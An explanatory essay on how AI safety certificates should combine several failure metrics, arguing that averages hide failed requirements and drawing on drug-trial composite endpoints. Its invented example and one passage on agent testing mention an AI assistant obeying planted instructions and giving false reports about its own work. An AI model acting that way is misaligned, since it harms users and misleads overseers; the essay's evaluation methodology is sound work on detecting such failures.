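# How certification decisions should combine several safety metrics without hiding failures

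## What does a certificate based on several safety metrics have to decide?

A safety certificate for an AI system is a formal finding that the system fails rarely enough for release or use. It usually rests on tests of several kinds of failure, because a system can be safe in one respect and unsafe in another. An assistant that almost never helps anyone build a weapon may still give dangerous advice to people in crisis. Each measured kind of failure is a metric. For each metric, the certifying authority sets a limit, which is the highest true failure rate it will accept. A metric and its limit form a requirement. Because testing produces several failure rates but the certificate is a single yes or no, the authority also needs a rule for turning the rates into a decision.

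Drug regulators already have rules of this kind, and people have proposed approving AI systems in a similar way for several years. *He Helped Create Modern AI* (Shibu, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, called in October 2026 for an approval system modelled on that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). By then, leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026).

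In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) reviewed AI regulation in the European Union, China and the United States and found no major framework that states an acceptable failure rate or a technical method for checking one. They propose that a public authority first set the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it covers, which is a judgement about values. A statistical test would then put an upper bound on the system's true failure rate. The order matters because anyone who sets the limit after seeing the results can choose one that the system already meets.

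### An invented example

Suppose a developer seeks a certificate for an AI assistant. A tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to provoke each of four failures, and the limit on each failure rate is 1 percent. All the figures are invented. "Planted instructions" are commands that an outsider hides in a web page or document for the assistant to read.

| Metric | Failures in 1,000 attempts | Observed rate | 95 percent upper bound |
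|---|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons | 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| Obeying planted instructions | 2 | 0.2% | 0.63% |
| False reports about its own work | 1 | 0.1% | 0.47% |
| Dangerous advice to people in crisis | 22 | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The limits apply to true failure rates, which tests can only estimate. A true rate is the share of failures in an endless run of attempts of the same kind. A system with a true rate of 2 percent will average 20 failures per 1,000 attempts, but one set of 1,000 may produce 14 and the next 27.

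The bounds in the table also depend on the prompts being independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that responses to such prompts tend to fail or succeed together. Ten rewordings of one request therefore provide less information than ten unrelated requests, and counting them as ten independent prompts would make the bounds too low.

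### Hypotheses, errors and bounds

A statistical test compares two statements that cannot both be true. The tester keeps the null hypothesis unless the data give strong reason to reject it, in which case they accept the alternative hypothesis. If one metric requires the true failure rate, p, to be 1 percent or less, a certifier who presumes the system is unsafe takes "p is above 1 percent" as the null and "p is 1 percent or less" as the alternative. For the whole certificate, the null is that the system breaks at least one requirement, and the alternative is that it meets all of them.

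A certifier may mistakenly approve a system that breaks a requirement, which is false certification, or turn away one that meets every requirement. If the null hypothesis is that the system is dangerous, false certification is a Type I error (wrongly rejecting the null), and turning away a system that meets every requirement is a Type II error (wrongly keeping it). Alpha is the largest Type I error probability that the test allows, commonly 5 percent. In drug trials, the usual figure is 2.5 percent for a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction only, according to *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), FDA's guidance on trials that measure several outcomes.

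With 1,000 attempts, a 1 percent limit and an alpha of 5 percent, a system passes a metric if it fails at most four times. A system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 percent has about a 2.9 percent chance of passing. Allowing a fifth failure would raise that chance to 6.6 percent, above alpha.

Power is the probability that a system passes when it meets the requirement by a given margin, and any statement of power has to include that margin. Under the four-failure rule, a system with a true failure rate of 0.2 percent passes about 95 percent of the time. At a true rate of 0.5 percent, half of what the certificate allows, it passes only 44 percent of the time. A developer whose system is only modestly better than the limit should expect to fail often or pay for more testing.

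The same test can take the form of an upper confidence bound, the highest true failure rate still compatible with the results at a stated confidence. The metric passes if the bound lies below the limit. For the weapons metric, with one failure in 1,000 attempts, the calculation starts from the probability of seeing at most one failure when the true rate is p:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ + 1000p(1 − p)⁹⁹⁹

The first term is the chance of no failures, and the second is the chance of exactly one. At p = 0.2 percent the sum is about 41 percent, so a single failure would not be unusual. At 0.3 percent it is 20 percent. The 95 percent upper bound on p is about 0.47 percent, where the sum falls to 5 percent (0.0087 + 0.0413). If p were at the 1 percent limit, one failure or none would occur in about one of every 2,000 repeats of the test.

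The 95 percent means that if testers repeatedly calculated bounds this way, at most 5 percent of the bounds would fall below the true rate. The probability that this particular assistant is safe also depends on what the certifier believed before the test, so it need not be 95 percent.

### Who has to prove what

A certifier could instead use "p is 1 percent or less" as the null hypothesis. The burden of proof then shifts to whoever suspects the system. Alpha now caps the chance of wrongly failing an acceptable system, but it doesn't cap the chance of certifying an unacceptable one.

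With 1,000 attempts and an alpha of 5 percent, a certifier who presumes a system is safe rejects it only if it fails 16 or more times, while one who presumes it is dangerous passes it only if it fails four or fewer times. Between five and 15 failures, the verdict depends entirely on the starting assumption. Had the assistant given dangerous crisis advice 12 times instead of 22, its observed rate would have been 1.2 percent, which is over the limit. A certifier who presumed safety would still have passed it, because a system exactly at the limit produces 12 or more failures about 30 percent of the time.

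Small tests widen the gap between presuming safety and presuming danger. If a system fails 5 percent of the time, the limit is 1 percent, and a certifier who presumes safety needs two failures in 20 tests to reject it, the system passes about 74 percent of the time. Under a presumption of danger, no system could pass with 20 tests, because even zero failures leaves an upper bound of about 14 percent on the failure rate. The developer therefore does best by testing little when safety is presumed and testing more when danger is presumed. FDA says in its 2022 guidance that failing to reject a null hypothesis does not show that it is true, since the sample may have been too small.

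The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has used both starting assumptions to judge whether wastewater from factories and treatment plants is toxic. A laboratory exposes water fleas, minnows or other organisms to the wastewater and compares them with a control group in clean water. The traditional analysis presumes that the wastewater is harmless. It limits the chance of wrongly calling harmless wastewater toxic to 5 percent, but EPA had never formally set a rate for the opposite mistake, according to *Module 6* (2024) of the agency's training course. If the test is imprecise, even large harm to the organisms may not be statistically significant, so toxic wastewater can pass. EPA's *National Pollutant Discharge Elimination System Test of Significant Toxicity Implementation Document* (2010) describes this problem and the opposite one, in which a very precise test classifies wastewater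 as toxic because of a trivial difference.

EPA also offers, as an option alongside the older methods, one that presumes the wastewater is toxic. The discharger has to show that the organisms do better than 75 percent of the control group's result for long-term effects and 80 percent for short-term effects. Running more replicates helps a discharger whose wastewater is harmless, so EPA argues that the method rewards good data.

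*EPA's New Test for Significant Toxicity (TST)*, a conference paper, objected that presuming toxicity raises dischargers' risk of false permit violations. That risk is real, and EPA tried to limit it by holding the chance of failing harmless wastewater to 5 percent. To do so, it accepted a 5 to 25 percent chance, depending on the organism and test, of passing wastewater at the toxic threshold. A presumption of danger therefore lets the certifier control the chance of false certification, but how strict it is depends on the alpha the certifier chooses.

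Writers on AI testing differ in which hypothesis they call the null. For example, Kaur makes acceptable risk the null hypothesis and elevated risk the alternative, but still calculates the probability of false certification directly. Anyone comparing error rates across papers therefore needs to check which mistake each rate refers to.

### The vocabulary of drug trials

Drug trials call a measured outcome an endpoint. FDA uses these terms for trials with more than one:

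- Primary endpoints are the outcomes on which the conclusion that a drug works depends.
- Secondary endpoints support that conclusion or show further benefits, and their results count once the drug has succeeded on the primary ones.
- Co-primary endpoints are two or more primary endpoints on all of which the drug must show an effect, such as relief of both pain and the most bothersome other symptom in migraine.
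- A composite outcome counts as having occurred when any one of several listed events occurs, such as a heart attack, a stroke or death.

The four-metric certificate most closely resembles a clinical trial with co-primary endpoints, since the assistant has to succeed on every metric. Statisticians also call such an all-must-pass rule an intersection-union test. When a trial needs success on only one of several endpoints, however, each extra endpoint adds another chance of a false positive.

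### How far the comparison with drugs goes

Much of the structure of approval regulation carries over to advanced AI. A company knows far more about its product than the regulator does, and requiring approval forces it to produce evidence before the public bears the risk. *Certified Safe* (2024), which argues for such regulation, adds that developers build their models through a fairly standard series of steps that match the checkpoints of an approval process well.

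The rules for co-primary endpoints, however, come from trials of whether drugs work, whereas a safety certificate has to show that harm is limited. FDA's 2022 guidance leaves out most safety analyses, covering them only where the sponsor (the company behind the drug) has specified formal hypothesis tests in advance. A nearer precedent is FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), guidance on heart risks from new diabetes drugs. Sponsors had to compare the rate of heart attacks, strokes and similar events on the new drug with the rate in a control group. Before applying for approval, they had to show that the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates was below 1.8. If it was between 1.3 and 1.8, they generally had to run a further trial after approval to show that it was below 1.3. FDA thus presumed that a drug was dangerous until the sponsor showed that its risk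 was below a numerical limit. FDA also considered the estimated ratio itself, and warned that an estimate of 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound under 1.8. In a later draft, FDA (2020) dropped the uniform requirement, after sponsors who followed it had shown that their new drugs carried no excess risk of this kind.

*Safety, Effectiveness, and Hemodynamic Performance of the Bovine Pericardium Organic Valvular Bioprosthesis* compared a replacement heart valve's rates of several complications with criteria from an international standard. The major rates were below twice the criterion, except that clotting on valves in the aortic position exceeded the recommended value. That excess came from one case in 438, which the study described as isolated, and it may well have been. But a certifier needs to decide before the results arrive whether exceeding one limit is enough to fail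 the product, because afterwards there will usually be a plausible reason to excuse it.

The comparison is weaker for the product itself. A drug's active ingredient stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, but a developer can retrain an AI system, rewrite its standing instructions or connect it to new tools within days of the test. The 1,000 attempts will then have tested only an earlier version of the system. Levy and Perl allow for retesting against the same published limit and the same range of inputs, which either confirms the original certificate or defeats it.

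Drug trials and AI tests also sample differently. A drug trial enrols patients who resemble the people who will take the drug, which is why FDA asked for older and sicker patients in its diabetes guidance. AI testers mostly choose or write their prompts. Kaur compared two public collections of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within the collections resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, and the collections may be closer to what attackers send. Still, a failure rate on chosen prompts sets no upper bound on the rate in use unless the tester can justify an assumption linking the two. Levy and Perl also cite research in which minor rewording switched leading language models between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5 to 20 percent, far above the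 1 percent limit in the example.

Weak prompts are a particular problem in an AI safety test because prompts that can't provoke a failure will produce a clean record for almost any system. Drug trials have a similar problem. Poor measurement tends to hide a drug's benefit, which hurts the sponsor if the trial is meant to show that the drug works. But if the trial is meant to show that the drug is no worse than another, poor measurement makes the two look alike and raises the chance of a false "no worse" verdict, as the European Medicines Agency explains in its draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025). The agency's best check is to include a placebo group and see whether the trial can detect the known benefit of an established drug. For AI, Kaur recommends first trying the prompts on a reference model known to have the dangerous capability.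 Kaur writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests expose them.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of certificates for AI agents that carry out multi-step tasks, warns that such results depend on assumptions that audits do not test, so they should not be read as unconditional claims of safety. For the invented assistant, the bound of 0.47 percent on help with weapons holds for this version of the system and for requests like those the tester sent.

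## When does an average hide a failed requirement?

The simplest way to turn several failure rates into one decision is to average them and compare the average with a limit, L. Give each metric a failure rate p and a weight w, with the weights adding up to 1. The rule then certifies a system if

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ ≤ L

Failure rates can't be negative, so no single term on the left can exceed L. For any one metric k, this means that

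pₖ ≤ L / wₖ

If a system never fails on the other metrics, its failure rate on one metric can be as high as the limit on the average divided by that metric's weight. Four equally weighted metrics each have a weight of 25 percent, so a 1 percent limit on the average allows the system to fail on one of them 4 percent of the time. With ten equally weighted metrics, the same limit allows 10 percent. The system could fail every time on a metric with a weight of 1 percent or less.

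Averaging lets a system exceed the strictest limit by the largest factor. Suppose a certifier accepts a failure rate of 0.1 percent for help with weapons and 1 percent for each of three other metrics, and limits the average to the mean of those four limits, 0.775 percent. If the other three failure rates were zero, the system could pass with a failure rate of 3.1 percent for help with weapons, 31 times the limit for that metric.

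Lowering the limit on the average doesn't solve the problem. With four equal weights, the limit would have to fall to 0.25 percent to guarantee that no metric exceeds 1 percent. That limit would reject a system that fails 0.5 percent of the time on every metric, even though it is well within every requirement. Any limit loose enough to accept that system also accepts one that fails 1.5 percent of the time on one metric and never on the other three, because the second system's average is 0.375 percent.

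### The invented assistant passes on average

The assistant in the earlier example failed 1, 2, 1 and 22 times in four sets of 1,000 attempts. Its average failure rate was 0.65 percent (26 in 4,000), with a 95 percent upper bound of about 0.90 percent, so it passes a 1 percent limit on the average at 95 percent confidence. But it gave dangerous advice to people in crisis in 2.2 percent of attempts, more than twice the limit for that metric. The averaged test allows up to 29 failures in total, so three more pieces of dangerous advice would not have changed the result.

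Bad luck in sampling does not explain this. If the assistant's true failure rates equalled the observed ones, it would pass the averaged test about 76 percent of the time, but it would pass a separate test of the crisis metric, with four failures allowed, only about three times in a million.

More testing makes the averaged test worse at catching this assistant. With 10,000 attempts per metric and the same failure rates, the upper bound on the average drops to about 0.72 percent and the assistant passes almost every time. Alpha still ensures that a system whose average failure rate is above 1 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, but it doesn't limit false certification. A system that fails 1.1 percent of the time on one metric and never on the others breaks a requirement, yet it is practically certain to pass.

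### Weak categories in real tests

*Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested commercial models on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour. An AI tool wrote 25 prompts for each kind from a written policy, such as a ban on impersonating real people, and graded the answers as safe or unsafe. Claude Haiku 3.5 had the best average, with 86.2 percent of its answers graded safe. On privacy and impersonation, it answered only 10 of 22 prompts safely, or 45.5 percent. None of the six models with averages above 83 percent did better. The 20 models together averaged 24.3 percent on privacy and impersonation and 95.7 percent on misinformation.

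Because the sample has only 22 prompts, Claude Haiku 3.5's true share of safe answers could be anywhere from about 24 to 68 percent. Even the top of that range is well below the model's overall average. Contreras works for the company that makes the testing tool, but a human rater who could not see the tool's grades agreed with 93 percent of them in a sample of 226. Part of the gap may come from the policy, which forbids any impersonation without consent. Contreras notes that developers may regard some impersonation of public figures as satire.

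*Raising the Bar for Chinese Adolescent LLM Safety* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models that anyone can download. An AI judge scored each reply to an invented teenager from −2, for clearly helping with something dangerous, to +2, for a safe and useful answer. Fifteen of the 715 single questions involved meeting online contacts, unfamiliar groups or adults offline. InternLM2.5-20B had the best overall mean, but it scored below zero on 12 of those 15 questions, compared with only 14.8 percent of all questions. Chance can't plausibly explain this gap, even with 50 topics in which one could appear. Every other model scored below zero on at least nine of the 15. Because these questions make up 2.1 percent of the total, failing all of them would add only 2.1 percentage points to a model's overall failure rate. The judge gave the lower score in 38 of its 40 disagreements with a human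 rater, so the true failure rates may be somewhat lower.

The same benchmark includes 100 longer conversations, divided equally into ten types by how the risk develops over several turns. In one type, the user builds a relationship with the model and then appeals to its loyalty. Wang and colleagues compared each model's overall mean with its mean on its two weakest types, and the median gap was 0.73 points. GLM-4-32B, the best model overall, averaged 1.31 points on all the conversations and 0.15 on its two weakest types.

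Some of that gap is noise. Even if all ten types were equally hard, the two lowest scores would be expected to fall roughly 0.5 points below the mean by chance, given ten conversations per type and scores this spread out. The types did differ in difficulty by more than chance would explain, so the weakness is real, but 0.73 points probably overstates it. The results on offline meetings are better evidence because all 13 models failed in the same place.

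An average over prompts can also hide a few very bad answers. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave 11 models 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three AI judges rated each answer for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information, and a formula combined the ratings into one harm score. On the worst 5 percent of prompts, the models' scores were about 4 to 11 times their overall means.

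Abhishek and colleagues' main results do not support their claim that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold on their worst prompts. The two models with the closest means, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 0.449 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.463, scored 3.78 and 3.50 on their worst prompts. Ranking the 11 models by the mean or by the worst 5 percent gives the same order, except that these two swap places. The mean was therefore a good guide to which models were more harmful, but it gave little indication of how harmful their worst answers were.

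That agreement between rankings doesn't always extend to risk categories. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), which tested models with adversarial questions in Chinese, found that the models' ranking changed from one category to another. Failures can also be concentrated on individual prompts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs produced no failures in three attempts, and a small number of prompts accounted for most of the failures. A 1 percent failure rate could therefore come from one prompt in 100 that causes a failure nearly every time, and an attacker could find and reuse that prompt.

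### Choices that change the average

A tester can change an average without changing the system, most obviously by changing the weights. If the tester pools all attempts, each metric's weight is its share of the attempts. Suppose the tester had tried the assistant 3,000 times on each of the three easier metrics and 1,000 times on the crisis metric. At the same failure rates, the average would drop from 0.65 to 0.34 percent, and the ceiling on dangerous crisis advice would rise from 4 to 10 percent.

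*Gate AI* (2026), a security benchmark, reports one average over all prompts and another that gives each source of prompts equal weight, and it recommends investigating any large gap between them. The second average still depends on the choice of how to divide prompts into sources, because splitting one source into two doubles its influence.

Experts can set the weights instead. *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) scores AI systems that check cancer treatment recommendations. The largest weight, 0.30, is for not endorsing unsupported therapies, and the smallest, 0.05, is for catching recommendations made with unsafe overconfidence. A system that caught none of the overconfident recommendations would directly lose only 5 points out of 100. *OpenMTB-Audit* reports that the ranking of systems stayed the same when each weight was moved up and down by 0.05. But lowering the smallest weight by 0.05 removes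 that component from the score. If the ranking is the same without it, a high rank doesn't show that a system catches overconfident recommendations.

*A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025) weights each test case from 1 to 5 according to its clinical risk, but 40 cases at the lowest risk level still count for more than five at the highest. The benchmark also reports results separately by medical department and risk level, which would reveal a problem that the total conceals. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (2025) argues that anyone who uses weights should explain them and show that a high or low score on one metric will not undermine the safety of the overall judgement.

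The choice of scale can also hide failures. On the −2 to +2 scale that Wang and colleagues used, one excellent answer cancels out one clearly dangerous answer, so a mean of zero could describe a model that is always useless or one that is dangerous half the time. Reporting safe rates instead of failure rates can make a large difference look small. The assistant was safe in 99.9 percent of weapons tests and 97.8 percent of crisis tests, but it failed 22 times as often in the crisis tests.

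Leaving out prompts can remove the hardest cases. Contreras dropped 24 of the 250 prompts because the AI grader had applied the policies to them inconsistently. Five of the dropped prompts concerned unqualified professional advice, the category with the second-lowest average, while two categories with higher averages lost none. Dropping the prompts may be reasonable, but a certificate would then not cover them.

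An average can leave out test items without the tester noticing. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a report on a Brazilian Portuguese model, describes an AI judge that refused to grade two of six safety items, regardless of the model's answers. The software averaged the other four without a warning, and the same thing had happened in all eight of the project's earlier result files. The developers now show how many items each average includes.

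Prompts that receive no answer raise a similar problem. If 200 of the 1,000 crisis prompts had timed out and the tester had counted them as safe, the assistant's failure rate on the prompts it answered would be 2.75 percent, not 2.2. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological risks and separated written refusals from requests that the company's service silently blocked. The blocked share was as high as 78.6 percent, and the separation changed how the models ranked on expected harm. A blocked request could reasonably count as safe in a certificate for the whole service, but not in one for the model alone, because a customer might use the model without the filter. For someone in crisis, receiving no answer may itself be a failure.

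Averaging within a metric can hide differences between languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test of Llama 3.1 8B on the same 75 prompts in six languages. None of the model's English answers were unsafe, but 35 of its 375 answers in the other five languages (9.3 percent) were. If 90 percent of a test's prompts were in English and the rest were spread evenly over the other languages, the same rates would average 0.93 percent, just under a 1 percent limit. A small AI classifier graded the answers, so the exact rates are uncertain.

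Other studies find differences between languages but disagree about their size. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, compared 12 South Asian languages and found that identical prompts received the same safety judgement across languages only 12.8 percent of the time. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which relied on human ratings, found that protections were only slightly weaker outside English and that the gap varied by type of harm. The weight formula also applies to groups of users. If teenagers send 5 percent of the prompts, a 1 percent limit on the overall failure rate allows a failure rate of up to 20 percent for teenagers.

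An average can also hide a faulty grader. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation*, Reynolds (2026) compared an AI judge's grades with his own labels for 54 model outputs. The grades matched his labels on 66.7 to 98.1 percent of outputs, depending on the type of label. But the judge's safety-risk grade matched his label on none of the outputs he marked as risky. The sample was small, and overall agreement could be high because few of the outputs were risky.

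### What averages are good for

The main advantage of an average is precision. If four metrics have the same failure rate and 1,000 attempts each, their average has half the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of a single metric.

Accuracy estimates for small categories can be very imprecise. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, repeatedly drew samples of 932 questions from a set of 9,324 for which they already knew all of one model's results. Each sample had about 27 questions for each of 34 types of task, and the estimates of the model's accuracy on a single type were typically off by about 8 percentage points. The standard error of overall accuracy, estimated from all 932 questions, would be no more than about 1.6 points.

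Kawano and colleagues reduced the typical error for a single task type to about 6 points with a statistical method that combines the tested model's own results on that type with a prediction based on related tasks and the results of earlier models. The noisier the model's own results, the more the estimate relies on the prediction. This is useful for tracking many categories over time, but it is risky for certification because the prediction can make an unusually dangerous category look safer than it is. The method's 95 percent intervals contained the true value for 93 to 95 percent of task types on average, which doesn't guarantee the same reliability for any particular type.

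Judging a system only by its worst metric creates the opposite problem, because the worst of many noisy results tends to look worse than it is. Suppose a system has a true failure rate of 0.5 percent on every metric and is tested 1,000 times on each. The highest observed rate will average about 0.74 percent with four metrics and 0.96 percent with 20.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this effect in comparisons of how well a model works for different groups of people. They proved that several common measures of the gap between groups are too high on average, and simulations showed the same for the rest. When they divided 5,000 simulated people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups and appeared even when the model worked equally well for every group. They corrected for this by subtracting the variation expected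 from sampling noise. In real income data, the uncorrected measure had suggested large differences by race and age in how often the model correctly identified high earners, but after the correction there was no clear evidence of either.

These are good reasons to use an average to track successive versions of a system or to rank systems roughly, as long as the prompts and weights stay the same. Even then, a ranking needs enough data. Contreras found a statistically significant difference among the 20 models overall, but no significant difference between any two of them after correcting for multiple comparisons. That analysis treated the large differences between categories as noise, which made the models harder to tell apart.

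An average can also justify refusing a certificate. If every metric has the same 1 percent limit and the true average is above 1 percent, at least one metric must be over its limit. A pooled test may detect this even when each metric has too few attempts to show it alone. But a passing average does not show that every metric passes, so some evaluators check the individual metrics first. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026), a framework for judging AI advice to industrial plants, gives no overall score to a recommendation that fails any mandatory check.

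Certifying on an average makes sense if the authority wants to limit total harm and would accept more failures of one kind in exchange for fewer of another. The weights should then reflect how much harm each kind of failure causes. The authority should also publish L/w for every metric, because those are the failure rates it has agreed to tolerate.

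## What have drug trials learned from merging several harms into one outcome?

Heart trials often combine death, heart attack and stroke into one composite outcome, and seldom average their rates. A patient who has a heart attack in March and dies in June therefore counts once. *Making Sense of Composite Endpoints in Clinical Research* explains that most trials analyse the time from the start of the trial to the first of these events, so this patient's event dates from March.

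Trials use composite outcomes mainly because they produce more events. The precision of a comparison between two treatments depends more on the number of events than on the number of patients. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that cuts risk by a fifth, a trial needs about 840 events. If 2 percent of patients die during the trial, that takes about 42,000 patients. If 6 percent die or have a heart attack or stroke, and the drug reduces all three equally, 14,000 are enough. A composite also needs only one statistical test, which avoids the higher risk of false positives that comes from testing each harm separately. Dayan, Grant and colleagues (2024), in *Composite end points and competing risks analysis*, add that a composite spares researchers from choosing one important outcome over the others.

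A composite differs from an averaged score in how it counts. Let p₁ to pₙ be the shares of patients who suffer each harm, and U the share who suffer at least one. Then

largest pₖ ≤ U ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

The composite rate equals the sum of the individual harm rates if no patient suffers more than one harm, and it equals the largest individual rate if everyone who suffers any harm also suffers the most common one. If four harms have rates of 4, 0, 0 and 0 percent, their average is 1 percent but the composite rate is 4 percent.

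The FDA distinguishes composites from multi-component endpoints, which combine several measurements of the same patient under a fixed rule. Some rules add or average scores, as rating scales for schizophrenia do. Others require each patient to meet set criteria. In trials of transplanted pancreatic cells for type 1 diabetes, for example, a patient can count as a success only if they have normal long-term blood sugar and no episodes of dangerously low blood sugar.

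Such a rule can produce a different result from co-primary endpoints. Suppose that on placebo 30 percent of migraine patients become free of pain, 30 percent become free of their worst other symptom, and 20 percent become free of both. A drug could raise the first two figures to 45 percent and leave the third at 20. It would succeed on both co-primary endpoints without raising the share of patients who get full relief. In the 2017 draft of its guidance, FDA warns of this gap between improvement across a group and improvement in individual patients.

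### When a composite is easy to interpret

According to FDA's 2022 guidance, the result on a composite outcome describes a drug's overall effect if the events in it have reasonably similar importance. If they don't, a favorable result may come mainly from preventing the least serious event, and the drug may even make a more serious one more common. FDA therefore wants sponsors to examine the results for every component and include them in the study report. These results can change how the composite result is interpreted, though not whether it is statistically significant. A sponsor who wants to claim an effect on one component has to plan that test in advance and adjust for testing multiple outcomes.

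EMEA's *Points to Consider on Multiplicity Issues in Clinical Trials* (2002), guidance from the European drug regulator, adds that researchers should expect the treatment to affect all the components similarly, and that it should at least not worsen the more important ones. A widely used set of criteria from 2005, summarised in *The Role of Sodium-Glucose Cotransporter-2 Inhibitors in Heart Failure Management*, also requires the components to occur at similar rates, because otherwise the most common event can determine the result.

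### What a count of first events omits

The RENAAL trial tested losartan, a blood pressure drug, in 1,513 patients with diabetic kidney disease. Its composite outcome was a doubling of creatinine (a substance that builds up in the blood as the kidneys weaken), kidney failure or death, whichever came first. This outcome occurred in 327 patients on losartan and 359 on placebo. These first events occurred at a 16 percent lower rate on losartan (a hazard ratio of 0.84). Of the first events, 52 percent were creatinine doublings, 19 percent kidney failures and 29 percent deaths.

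FDA's 2017 draft sets these first events beside a count of every patient who ever had each event:

| Event | First events, losartan / placebo | Hazard ratio | All patients with the event, losartan / placebo | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine doubling | 162 / 198 | 0.75 | 162 / 198 | 0.75 |
| Kidney failure | 64 / 65 | 0.93 | 147 / 194 | 0.71 |
| Death | 101 / 96 | 0.98 | 158 / 155 | 1.02 |

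The breakdown of first events leaves out 212 of the 341 patients whose kidneys failed and 116 of the 313 who died, because they had already had another event. It makes losartan appear to have almost no effect on kidney failure, although the drug cut the rate by 29 percent. Counting only first events could hide a harm in the same way.

Counting every occurrence can also mislead. Patients who die early can't later develop kidney failure, so a drug that killed people could appear to protect their kidneys. And if doctors change a patient's treatment after the first event, later events are weak evidence of the original drug's effects.

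If a test of an AI agent ends each task at the first failure, it will miss later failures, just as RENAAL's first-event breakdown leaves out later events. If the agent tends to obey a planted instruction early in a task and give a false report at the end, the log will contain many obeyed instructions and few false reports. Testers can avoid this by letting the task continue in an isolated environment and recording every failure.

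### How often composites mislead

*Composite outcomes in randomized trials* (Freemantle, Calvert and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 167 trials from nine medical journals whose primary outcome was a composite that included death from any cause. The treatment had a statistically significant effect on the composite but not on deaths in 60 trials, and on both in only 19. It would be a mistake to take the composite results in those 60 trials as evidence about deaths. The treatments may still have saved lives, since a trial large enough to show an effect on the composite often has too few deaths to show an effect on deaths alone.

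*Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials* (Ferreira-González, Busse and colleagues, 2007) examined the components of the combined outcomes in 114 trials. Eleven doctors sorted the events into five classes by their importance to patients. Across the trials, treatment reduced deaths by 8 percent and events of minor importance by 33 percent. The less important events were also more common. In a typical control group, 3.3 percent of patients died, while 12.3 percent had an event of moderate importance, such as a hospital admission for chest pain.

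Ferreira-González and colleagues took 46 composite outcomes that mixed serious events with much less serious ones and estimated the results without the less serious events. Of the 27 that were statistically significant, only seven remained so. Some would have lost significance because fewer events were left. But the typical reduction in risk also shrank, from 24 percent for the full composites to 17 percent without the less serious events and 13 percent for the most serious events alone.

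One example is a trial of radiation treatment for 120 patients whose heart bypass grafts had narrowed again. The composite outcome of death, heart attack or a repeat procedure to reopen the vessel fell from 43 events to 22 with treatment. Deaths and heart attacks made up six of the 43 and five of the 22. The treatment clearly reduced repeat procedures, but the trial provided almost no information about whether it prevented deaths or heart attacks.

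Researchers often overstate such results. *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, a later systematic review, included 16 trials with a statistically significant effect on the composite outcome. In 11 of them, the abstract's conclusion falsely implied that the effect extended to the most important component.

Trials still combine very different events. *Bias in the Composite Outcomes of Kidney-Cardio Protective Trials* (2026) examined 38 composites from eight trials in chronic kidney disease. Twenty included a sustained fall in a laboratory measure of kidney function and 24 included cardiovascular death, so at least six included both.

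### Trials in which a serious harm rose

*Effects of extended-release metoprolol succinate in patients undergoing non-cardiac surgery* (POISE Study Group, 2008) compared metoprolol, a drug that slows the heart, with placebo in 8,351 patients. The composite outcome was cardiovascular death, non-fatal heart attack or non-fatal cardiac arrest within 30 days. It occurred in 5.8 percent of patients on metoprolol and 6.9 percent on placebo, a statistically significant improvement. Yet 129 patients on metoprolol died, compared with 97 on placebo, and 41 had strokes, compared with 19. NEJM Clinician, a journal digest for doctors, attributes the extra deaths to low blood pressure, slow heartbeat and stroke.

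The composite improved because metoprolol prevented heart attacks: there were 176 on metoprolol and 239 on placebo. The composite left out non-fatal strokes and deaths from non-cardiovascular causes, but adding them would probably not have revealed the harm. If no patient had more than one event, the total of deaths, strokes and heart attacks would have been 346 on metoprolol and 355 on placebo. The two groups would have looked nearly the same, although 32 more people died on metoprolol.

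The DREAM trial of rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug, is a less direct example because its composite outcome did not include heart failure, the harm that increased. *Effect of rosiglitazone on the frequency of diabetes in patients* (2006) reports that 5,269 people at high risk of diabetes received the drug or a placebo. The composite of diabetes or death occurred in 306 people on rosiglitazone and 686 on placebo, a 60 percent reduction. Fourteen people on the drug developed heart failure, compared with two on placebo.

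Montori, Isley and Guyatt (2007), in *Waking up from the DREAM of preventing diabetes with drugs*, object to describing the DREAM trial's result as a 60 percent reduction in death or diabetes. The drug had no detectable effect on deaths, so the benefit was a 62 percent reduction in diabetes diagnoses. The investigators had included death because patients who died might otherwise have developed diabetes, but Montori and colleagues consider it implausible that the drug would lower the diabetes rate by killing people.

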